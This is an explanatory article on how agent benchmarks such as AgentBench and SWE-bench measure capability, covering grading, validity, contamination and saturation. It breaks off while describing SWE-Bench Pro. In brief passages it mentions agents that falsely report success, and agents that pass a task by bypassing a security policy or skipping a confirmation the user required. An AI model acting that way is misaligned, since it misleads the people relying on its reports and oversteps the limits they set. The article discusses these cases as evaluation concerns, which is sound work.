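# How LLM agent benchmarks such as AgentBench, SWE-bench and AgentClinic measure capability, and what they leave out

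## What is an agent benchmark, and what makes its score valid?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare different systems on the same test. For language models, the tasks used to look like exam questions. In MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks an answer to each question and a program checks it against an answer key. An agent benchmark gives the model tools and an environment to use them in. The model acts, sees what happened and uses that to choose its next action, often over many rounds, before the result is scored.

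Three influential agent benchmarks set very different tasks. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests language models' general reasoning and decision-making in eight environments, from a Linux terminal to a card game. SWE-bench (2023) gives a model a real issue from an open-source Python project and has it change the code to fix the problem. AgentClinic has a model diagnose a simulated patient, played by a second language model working from a written case.

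AI companies publish scores on such tests when they release a model. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a table comparing them to rival models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the same practice and adds that the results inform the company's decisions on deployment and safety. Some of those decisions fall under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI tightened isolation, encryption and monitoring around it. Benchmarks are only one input to these judgements, but a benchmark that misstates capability introduces an error into them.

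### One task, followed through

Liu and colleagues give an example of an AgentBench operating-system task in which the agent must find how many users on a Linux machine have a home directory outside the usual /home folder. Their appendix describes how such a task runs.

First, a program starts a container, an isolated Linux system inside another computer, and runs a script to prepare it, for instance by creating accounts. The container is the *environment*, the thing the agent acts on. In other tasks, the environment might be a code repository, a website or a simulated patient.

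The model then receives the question, with instructions on how to reply. In each round it writes a short thought followed by one action, either a terminal command or a final answer. A language model only produces text, so another program, called the *scaffold* or harness, extracts the command, runs it in the container and adds the output to the conversation. The scaffold also supplies the prompts and tools, and controls how much of the earlier conversation stays in the model's input. AgentBench's scaffold shortens long outputs, drops the oldest rounds once the conversation passes about 3,500 tokens (word fragments), and by default allows eight rounds for an operating-system task.

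The *agent* is the language model running in this loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until it stops or runs out of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

A competent agent might start by printing /etc/passwd, the file that lists the accounts on a Linux system. If the output is cut off, the agent can run a command to count the matching lines instead. If that command returns 21, the agent submits 21 as its answer and the loop ends.

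The *grader* then determines whether the attempt succeeded. In this environment, it is a chain of small scripts. The first receives the agent's answer, each later one also receives the outputs of the scripts before it, and the attempt passes only if every script exits without an error. For tasks that change something, such as making files read-only, the scripts inspect the machine itself to guard against an agent that merely reports success. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Other benchmarks grade with a test suite, a string match or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades the work).

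A benchmark repeats this over many tasks (144 in AgentBench's operating-system test set) and in the simplest case reports the share that the agent passed. That share depends on how repeated runs are counted, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times.

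### The formal description

Liu and colleagues describe an agent task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. It has six parts, written (S, A, T, R, U, O).

| Symbol | Part | In the user-counting task |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Every condition the container could be in: its files, accounts and running programs |
| A | Actions | Any terminal command, or committing a final answer |
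| T | Transition function | How the machine responds: given a state and an action, T yields the next state |
| R | Reward | The mark: 1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise |
| U | Instructions | The possible requests, here the request to count users |
| O | Observations | The text that the terminal returns |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only what its commands print, not the state itself, so part of the skill is working out what to look at. Liu and colleagues record a run as a sequence (u₀, a₀, …, uₖ, aₖ), in which u₀ contains the instruction, each later u contains the environment's reply, and each a is the agent's response. An exam question is the special case in which the run stops at a₀.

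The six parts describe the task but not the scaffold, which also affects the score. The reward R is correct by definition in the notation, but in a real benchmark somebody has to write a grader, and that grader may not agree with R.

### From the grader's verdict to the capability

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a benchmark has to meet before its score can stand for a capability. *Outcome validity* is the condition that the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact solved the task. *Task validity* is the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being measured. Together they make a chain:

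capability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing verdict

The user-counting task would lack outcome validity if the grader accepted any reply containing "21", because an agent could pass by listing every number up to 100. It would lack task validity if the set-up script left the answer in a file in the agent's working folder, because an agent that knew nothing about Linux accounts could copy the answer from there.

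Each "if and only if" can also fail in the other direction. A grader that rejects "twenty-one" marks a correct answer wrong, and even an expert would fail a task if the container didn't give the agent permission to read the account list.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why these conditions are harder to meet for agent benchmarks than for multiple-choice tests. The designers have to build an environment and tools, any of which may be faulty, and the agent produces code, a changed file or free text instead of a letter. Wording tasks clearly is also hard. Linux creates accounts for its own services, most with home directories outside /home, so the right answer to the example depends on whether those accounts count as "users". AgentBench's prompt contains a similar slip. In its worked demonstration, the question is how many files are in /etc, and the answer of 220 comes from a command that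 also counts subdirectories. Anthropic's working standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. It also recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer.

Task validity and outcome validity are sometimes hard to tell apart. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues, who found flaws of each kind in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed, introduce this case as a failure of task validity but later list it under their checks for outcome validity. The classification depends on whether leaving the ticket unchanged counts as solving the task.

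Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, focus on one half of task validity, the condition that success must require the capability. They apply it to the tasks, the scoring and everything the agent can inspect, change or get feedback from. An agent can violate the condition without breaking any rule. For example, if an ordinary web search turns up a published solution, a pass is evidence of searching, not problem-solving. They call for more checking as benchmarks move from fixed questions towards live environments, because the added realism gives an agent more to see or alter. Any of these additions may open a *shortcut*, a way to pass without using the capability. Their condition protects only against scores that are too high, since a task that nobody can pass satisfies it trivially.

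*Contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data, can break task validity even when the environment and grader work perfectly. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test item appears unchanged in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears in reworded form. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, which improves their results even if they don't memorise the answers. If every run of the user-counting task used the same accounts and somebody had posted the answer online, a model might commit 21 without opening a file. Contamination depends on both the model and the benchmark, so a test can be valid for one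 model but not for another trained a year later.

### From the capability to the world

If both conditions hold, the score shows that the agent can do these tasks in this environment, but not that it will do as well in ordinary use. For example, an agent that counts users correctly in fresh containers might still get the number wrong on a company server that keeps its accounts in a central directory instead of a local file.

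*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, whether the test measures the capability at all, from external validity, whether the capability carries over to the setting where people will use the agent. A token budget so small that it halts an agent mid-task threatens internal validity. External validity suffers when one localised failure makes an agent useless in practice even as its overall score rises. A grader that checks only the end result also misses safety problems, because it will pass an agent that got there by bypassing a security policy or skipping a confirmation that the user required.

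Psychologists and other social scientists have long worried about the same step, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows their vocabulary. Content validity concerns whether a test covers a whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. As an example of poor coverage, the paper cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. Predictive validity concerns whether the score forecasts performance in deployment. Checking this requires data from outside the benchmark, even if its designers have tested the grader carefully.

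A benchmark may also not measure the specific capability it is named for. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. The rankings from benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", agreed as strongly as those from benchmarks that shared a label. The correlations alone cannot show whether the tests fail to separate the concepts or whether models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest.

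### When a benchmark stops separating systems

A valid benchmark can stop being useful through *saturation*, when the best systems score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. That maximum may be below 100%, since some tasks may be impossible or badly graded. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models' scores are statistically alike but far below the maximum, so a later advance may separate them again. Nearly half of the 60 text-based benchmarks it examined were saturated.

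Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a finite test. For a score s on n tasks, they take the standard error as √(s(1−s)/√n), using √n instead of the usual n so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. They divide the gap by the standard error of the difference and compute exp(−ratio²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to that error.

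For SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench screened by human engineers, R&D World (2026) lists scores of 95.5%, 95.0% and 93.9% for three Anthropic models. The highest and lowest differ by eight tasks. The index, calculated from these three scores instead of the usual five, is 0.94, which Akhtar and colleagues label "very high" saturation. Dividing by n instead of √n lowers it to 0.28, which they would label "low", although the gap would still not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In their own sensitivity check, switching formulas barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% kept the same label, so the order is more trustworthy than the labels.

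Anthropic notes that when agents approach a benchmark's maximum score, only the most difficult tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in capability may add very little to the score.

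## How does AgentBench measure general reasoning?

Liu and colleagues built AgentBench because most earlier agent benchmarks had only one environment. They tested the same models in eight environments, of which three involve code, three are games and two are based on websites. "General reasoning" here means doing well across all eight. None of them tests reasoning separately from skills such as writing SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or replying in the required format.

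### The eight environments

| Environment | Typical task | Actions in each round | Metric | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Make all files in a folder read-only except the user's own | Run terminal commands, or finish | Success rate | 144 |
| Database | Count a country's medals, or change a record | Run one SQL statement, or answer | Success rate | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | Call one of seven query tools, or answer | F1 (overlap with the correct answers) | 150 |
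| Card game | Beat a scripted opponent with a team of four "fish" | Choose a fish, an attack and a target | 70% win rate, 30% damage done | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Work out the story behind a strange event | Ask a yes-or-no question | Share of key plot points found | 50 |
| Household | Put a clean bar of soap on the countertop | Choose from a list, such as "open cabinet 2" | Success rate | 50 |
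| Web shopping | Buy a product that fits a description and a price limit | Search, or click a button | Closeness of the match, from 0 to 1 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Find a popular recent post and upvote it | Pick a page element, then click, type or select | Share of steps correct | 100 |

Liu and colleagues created five of these environments and adapted three from existing datasets: household tasks from ALFWorld, shopping from WebShop and browsing from Mind2Web. Many of the database and knowledge-graph questions also come from older datasets, but their interactive set-up is new.

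Eight annotators based about half of the operating-system tasks on popular Stack Overflow questions, spending around two hours on each problem. GPT-4 wrote most of the other half, and Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks whose reference solution passed the checking scripts. GPT-4 was also one of the models they tested, and it scored highest in this environment.

The database grader requires a text answer to match the correct one exactly, except for the order of items and the way numbers are written. If the task is to insert or update a record, the grader computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole table and compares it with the hash of the correctly modified table.

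In the knowledge-graph environment, the agent queries Freebase, a network of more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Freebase is far too large to fit in a prompt, so the agent explores it with tools that list an entity's relations, follow one of them, intersect two sets or count the results. Every question needs at least five tool calls, and the agent may make up to 15. The agent's F1 score combines precision p, the share of its answers that are right, with recall r, the share of the right answers that it found: F1 = 2pr/(p + r). If the full answer has six cyclones and the agent names four, three of them correct, then p = 0.75, r = 0.5 and F1 = 0.6.

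The card game is a simplified version of Aquawar, which came from a student competition at Tsinghua University. Each fish has 400 health points and its own skills. In a second stage, the agent also guesses the hidden identities of the opposing fish. An agent that fails five times to produce a legal move loses the game.

The puzzles use another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, as both host and grader. In one of them, people visit an abandoned building to test an online claim that its staircase has one step fewer at night. They return the next day and find no stairs. GPT-3.5-turbo breaks this story into five key points, answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and marks which points the agent has found. An agent that finds two of the five points scores 40%.

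WebShop gives partial credit too. Its database contains about a million products scraped from Amazon, and the score for a purchase is

(matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 if the product is of the wrong type. Suppose that the user asks for two attributes and one option. A product of the right type that lacks one attribute but is otherwise correct scores 3/4.

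Of the eight tasks, web browsing is the most like an exam. The agent sees recorded snapshots of a website instead of a live one. A small language model first narrows the page down to ten candidate elements, which the agent receives as multiple-choice questions. A step counts as correct only if the agent picks the same element and operation as the person who recorded the task, so a different route to the same goal gets no credit. Liu and colleagues report results for single steps because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

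### The overall score

A plain average of the eight results would give the most influence to environments where scores run high, such as shopping. Liu and colleagues instead divide each result by the average that the first 27 models achieved in that environment, and then take the mean of the eight ratios. For model m, with score x in environment e and 27-model average a:

overall score(m) = (1/8) × Σₑ x(m, e) / a(e)

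For GPT-4, with the environments in the same order as in the table, this gives

(42.4/10.8 + 32.0/13.0 + 58.8/13.9 + 74.5/12.0 + 16.6/3.5 + 78.0/13.0 + 61.1/30.7 + 29.0/11.6) / 8

= (3.93 + 2.46 + 4.23 + 6.21 + 4.74 + 6.00 + 1.99 + 2.50) / 8 ≈ 4.01

GPT-4's score of 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average 2023 model, with every environment counting equally.

The weights look less equal to a developer trying to raise the score. A percentage point in the puzzles, where the average was 3.5, adds almost nine times as much as a point in shopping, where it was 30.7. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, and roughly 35% of that would come from the 50 puzzles. An agent that solved every puzzle and failed everything else would score 3.57, more than Claude 3 Opus achieved across all eight environments (3.11). GPT-3.5-turbo grades the puzzles, the most heavily weighted environment.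 Liu and colleagues compared it with human judges and found it more lenient on two secondary measures, especially towards open models, but considered its scoring of key points as good as a person's.

The weighting made little difference among the leading models, since a plain average puts the top six in the same order. It mattered more lower down, where Vicuna-7B and CodeLlama-13B, two small open models, tie with a weighted score of 0.56 even though CodeLlama's plain average is about twice as high (10.2% against 4.9%). Vicuna makes up the difference by scoring 6.4% on the puzzles, where CodeLlama scored zero.

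Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later scores could be compared with earlier ones. When they added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4 in 2024, they kept the weights based on the average scores of the original 27 models, 19 of which were open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The weights therefore reflect what was hard for mostly small models in 2023, which may be very different from what is hard for agents now.

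### The results in 2023

GPT-4 came first overall and in six of the eight environments. It succeeded in 78% of the household tasks. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that it was usable in practice for those tasks, but they did not consider it a usable agent in general. The eight commercial models, available only through their companies' interfaces, averaged 2.15. The 19 open models, which anyone could download, averaged 0.51, and the best of them, CodeLlama-34B, reached 0.96. Liu and colleagues stressed this gap because some developers were then calling open models comparable to GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4.

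The results also give some reason to doubt that the eight environments measure one general ability. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, scored 43.8% in shopping, compared with 25.3% for Llama 2. In the card game, CodeLlama scored 0% and Llama 2 scored 26.4%. The card game has no template to copy, but Liu and colleagues point out that the shopping prompt includes a worked example and that a model can do reasonably well by copying its steps.

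### Why the models failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. The table gives the percentage of runs in each category across all models, next to the average score. It omits a small category of runs that exceeded the model's input limit, which happened with only two older models.

| Environment | Average score | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
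| Operating system | 10.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 13.0 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.0 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

AgentBench concludes that running out of turns was the main cause of failure and that it shows weak reasoning and decision-making. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the failure categories mean different things in different environments.

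Most of the database failures are format errors. A reply that doesn't match one of the permitted patterns fails immediately, with no retry, and this ended more than half of all runs. Even GPT-4 sometimes made this mistake. When asked to change a sports team's capacity, it explained how an SQL update works and gave a generic template, but left out the required "Action" label and the command itself. Following instructions is part of being a useful agent, so a low score has some meaning, but it is poor evidence about whether a model can reason about a database.

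The 82.5% figure for the puzzles is little evidence of whether the turn limit was too tight. A game ends early only if the agent works out the story, so an agent that guesses badly will run out of turns however many it has. In the knowledge graph task, however, an agent can submit an answer at any time. The worked example in the prompt takes seven tool calls, about half the limit, yet the agent never answered in 67.9% of runs. Some of those agents may have been slow and others stuck, since these runs include ones in which a model kept repeating itself.

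For the operating system tasks, the table gives clearer evidence that the models themselves were at fault. Three quarters of the runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most failures were wrong answers or commands that didn't complete the task.

One household example shows how hard it can be to separate the model's mistakes from the scaffold's. GPT-4, asked to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop, searched the cabinets, basins and toilet, then reported failure. When nothing happened, it looked again, found the soap on the countertop, washed it and put it back. GPT-3.5-turbo opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth and closed it. It then tried to examine cabinet 2 without going there first, and got the reply that cabinet 1 was closed. It reopened cabinet 1 and repeated the same steps until the scaffold stopped the run, as it does after three identical messages in a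 row.

GPT-3.5-turbo clearly stopped following its plan, but the scaffold may have made this worse. When a reply isn't valid, the scaffold replaces it with the available action whose wording is most similar. "Examine cabinet 1" differs from the model's action by one character, so the scaffold may have substituted it without indicating the change in its response.

AgentBench limits conversation history to 3,500 tokens. The scaffold keeps the original instruction and notes how many messages are missing, but an agent on a long household task could still forget which cabinets it had searched. Liu and colleagues did not compare results with and without this limit, or with more turns, so their results don't show how many failures the limit caused.

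Later work suggests that the number of turns allowed can change which model looks better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training favours the behaviour that earned rewards. The trained models' advantage shrank, disappeared or reversed when the turn limit was tighter. The tests included an SQL environment similar to AgentBench's.

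Comparing commercial and open models gives a rough idea of how much format mattered overall. Commercial models ended 61.5% of runs normally, and open models 39.1%. Running out of turns was 12.0 percentage points more common among open models, and invalid actions were 9.0 points more common. The difference in invalid formats was the smallest, at 4.4 points, though format dominated the database results.

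### What AgentBench leaves out

AgentBench is text-only, so an agent reads web pages as code and never has to interpret a screenshot or a chart. The tasks are also short. Liu and colleagues estimate that each problem takes between 5 and 50 rounds, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can stay on task through several hours of work. They also report no human scores, and it is hard to judge a puzzle score as low as 16.6% without knowing how many key points a person finds in 25 questions.

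The benchmark's score also leaves out cost, so an agent that spends ten times as much as another gets the same score for the same answers. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists cost alongside accuracy. On AssistantBench, a test of web assistance, an agent using OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15.15, while the same scaffold with GPT-5 scored 35.2% for $41.69.

### The function-calling version

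Recent AgentBench scores mostly come from a revised version, AgentBench-FC. "FC" stands for function calling, which *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* defines as a model's ability to invoke external functions or tools in response to a user's request. In this version, the model writes its actions as structured requests with a standard layout, rather than in a format invented for each environment.

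Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *AgentRL*, where they used it for both training and testing. It keeps the operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and shopping environments but drops the card game, puzzles and web browsing. It also drops the 2023 weights, so the overall score is now a plain average of five percentages. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

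GPT-5 scored 52.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored 58.2%. A model with only 3 billion parameters scored 60.0% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on these five environments with reinforcement learning, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same way scored 70.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model's higher score does not show that it is a better general reasoner than GPT-5, because it was trained many times on each kind of task, while the commercial models received only prompts.

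Zhang and colleagues also trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, each on a single environment. The success rates in the table, given in percent, show how narrow the resulting skill can be.

| Training | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Household only | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
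| Database only | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Knowledge graph only | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Operating system only | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Shopping only | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 |

Training on household tasks raised the model's score on them from 8.7% to 89.7% but slightly lowered its shopping score. But every kind of training improved the operating-system results, and training on shopping raised the database score by almost ten points. The models plausibly improved on other tasks because they learned to make valid function calls, though the experiment doesn't separate this from better reasoning.

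Training on all five environments raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AgentBench-FC average from 37.2% to 70.4%. Its overall score on the Berkeley leaderboard, which was not part of the training, rose only from 59.9% to 61.4%.

Even without special training, a model's scores can differ widely across tasks, which an average doesn't show. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking, its operating-system score rose from 36.5% to 53.1%, while its knowledge-graph score fell from 59.8% to 38.2%.

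The benchmark has also fallen out of use for comparing the newest models. Zhang and colleagues' models held the first five places on Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard*, a third-party tracker of mostly self-reported results, when it was last updated in April 2026. The most recent general-purpose model in the top ten was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, which scored 58.9%.

### What has taken its place

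No single later benchmark includes all eight of AgentBench's environments. Researchers now tend to test agents broadly by running several benchmarks, many of which cover one area in more depth than AgentBench does.

GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web and use other tools. τ-bench simulates customer service, though, as already mentioned, an agent can pass some of its tasks by doing nothing. Current systems do much better on both than earlier ones did. As of July 2026, Steel.dev listed top scores of 92.4% on GAIA, 88.2% on τ-bench, and 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses Mind2Web's type of task on live websites.

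Terminal-Bench is the nearest successor to AgentBench's operating-system environment, and its hardest tasks left more room for improvement. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the best published systems completed about 38% of the hardest long tasks in mid-2026. A related benchmark, Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, has 46 tasks in 21 domains that take hours instead of minutes. By mid-2026, the best open models trailed the best proprietary systems on Terminal-Bench by about 8 to 12 percentage points, much less than the gap on AgentBench in 2023.

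Rankings have also begun to test the scaffold along with the model. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same simple scaffold and attributed the results to the models. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* (2026) evaluates complete systems, including their tools, planning, memory and recovery from errors, because changing any of these can greatly change a model's score and cost.

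## How does SWE-bench measure software engineering?

While AgentBench tests many skills briefly, SWE-bench concentrates on changing existing software, using problems that real users reported and programmers fixed. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took these problems from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and coordinate changes to it.

On GitHub, each project keeps its files and their history in a *repository*. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an *issue*. To resolve the issue, a programmer writes a *patch*, which lists the lines to remove and add, and submits it as a *pull request*. The project's maintainers can then discuss the change and accept ("merge") it. A careful programmer also includes *unit tests*, short programs that run one part of the code and check the result. A unit test for an addition function might call it with 2 and 3, and fail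 unless it returns 5.

A merged pull request with tests therefore contains most of what a benchmark task needs. The issue states the problem, the programmer's change (the *gold patch*) is the reference solution, and the tests can be used to grade other solutions.

### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django (for building websites), matplotlib (for drawing charts) and astropy (for astronomy). They kept only merged pull requests that changed a test file and resolved an issue, which they detected from phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.

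For each candidate, a program then restored the repository to its state before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, applied the gold patch, and ran the tests again. A candidate stayed in only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. These *fail-to-pass* tests show whether a change resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times, called *pass-to-pass* tests, show whether it breaks anything that used to work.

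Jimenez and colleagues also dropped candidates that wouldn't install, and tried to drop those whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduced, since nobody could pass such a test without guessing the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests. Django supplied 850 of them and Flask, another web framework, only 11, so a model's overall score depends far more on its performance on Django than on Flask.

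### One task, from issue to verdict

One of the astropy tasks concerns QDP files, which are plain-text data tables. A command such as "READ SERR 1 2" in the file describes the errors on the measurements. Astropy recognised these commands only in capitals. A user reported that a file containing "read serr 1 2" crashed Astropy, although the original QDP program accepts either case.

The model gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the gold patch or the new tests. Jimenez and colleagues also leave out comments posted after the programmer started submitting changes, since these might give away the solution. The repository still contains the project's older tests, which an agent can run to check its work.

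The gold patch changes two lines of code. The first change makes astropy ignore capitalisation when it identifies the type of line it is reading. The second lets "no" as well as "NO" stand for a missing value.

Claude 2, the strongest model in the original experiments, found the pattern that recognises commands and changed "READ" and the rest of the command to lower case. The new pattern would match the file in the issue but would no longer match files with commands in capitals.

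To grade this answer, a program restores the repository, installs the software, adds the new tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. This task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and some of the existing ones, so the task counted as unresolved. The patch may have failed the new test because it still rejected a lower-case "no", which the issue doesn't mention.

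The rule is the same for every task:

task resolved ⇔ every fail-to-pass test passes and every pass-to-pass test passes

resolve rate = resolved tasks / all tasks

A missing test result counts as a failure. If a patch can't be applied to the code, the evaluation program tries to repair the patch's formatting, and the task scores zero if that doesn't work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so an agent can fix the reported bug and still score zero because its patch breaks one pass-to-pass test.

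This strictness made little difference to the early results. In one experiment, Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that could be applied to the code, and 110 of them passed all the tests. Only 26 others passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else, while 907 did not pass a single fail-to-pass test.

The rule is lenient in other ways. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage that the project's other tests would reveal. It also does not assess code quality. Jimenez and colleagues found that models' working solutions were often less readable or efficient than the human ones, and warned that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code.

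### Large repositories, small changes

The average repository in SWE-bench has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,010 files, not counting tests. The average issue is 195 words long. The average gold patch adds or removes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, or roughly one line for every 13,000 in the repository. A few very large patches raise the average, and the median patch changes about 15 lines, usually within one function.

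Much of the work in SWE-bench is finding the code that needs to change. No model in 2023 could read a whole repository at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a standard search method, BM25, to pick files that shared words with the issue. The model read those files and wrote a patch in one reply. It had no tools and could not run the code, so these first results did not measure agents.

Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks this way, partly because the search, with room for 27,000 tokens, missed every relevant file in almost half of them. But writing a correct fix was hard for models even when they were given the right code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch changed, it still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks. Cutting those files down to the lines that needed editing, with 15 lines of context on either side, raised the figure to 5.9%.

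### Why the design spread

SWE-bench's main attraction is that it reuses laborious work that programmers had already done. AgentBench needed annotators to write many of its tasks, but GitHub has an enormous supply of merged pull requests, which come with a problem, a solution and tests. Grading requires no human judge, and researchers can add new tasks as programmers fix new issues.

The same method also produces training data. Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 more issues and fixes from 37 other repositories and used them to train their own models. Later researchers used tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing the tests.

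By late 2026, SWE-bench had become a standard reference for research on coding agents. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 849 studies that cited it. It also influences companies, which use coding scores to decide which tools to buy, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out.

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues had to work out by hand how to install each release of each project. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes this manual work as an obstacle to expanding the benchmark, and names two successors, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that use software agents to collect issues and set up the environments. Both can keep adding recent issues, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

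Programmers write the borrowed tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same issue, as OpenAI notes. Several later versions try to address this problem.

### What the later versions were meant to repair

| Version | Tasks | Programming languages | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Python | The original set |
| Lite | 300 | Python | Make testing cheaper and the tasks more approachable |
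| Verified | 500 | Python | Remove unclear issues and unfair tests |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | Seven, including Java and C++ | Extend the test beyond Python |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Nine, including Java and Ruby | Extend the test beyond Python |
| Pro | 1,865 (731 public) | Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript | Set larger tasks and reduce contamination |

Jimenez and colleagues also made SWE-bench Lite, because running all 2,294 tasks was slow and expensive, and scores near zero made it hard for developers to tell whether they were making progress. Lite's tasks are more self-contained, are mostly bug fixes, and come from 11 of the 12 projects.

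OpenAI released Verified in August 2024 because it believed the original benchmark underestimated models. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to show what the tests required, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three independently checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that there were 93 reviewers.

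Other groups addressed the restriction to Python. SWE-bench Multilingual, which *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes as manually curated, draws on 42 repositories. SWE-bench Multimodal added images. The original experiments had ignored them, even though 32% of the matplotlib tasks include an image in the issue.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) redesigned the benchmark more thoroughly in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They noted that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines, and they excluded such small edits. Pro's reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The team also limited each repository to 100 tasks, so no project dominates as Django does in the original.

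The company behind Pro, Scale AI, divided the tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belong to start-ups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps these private so that it can check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public set.

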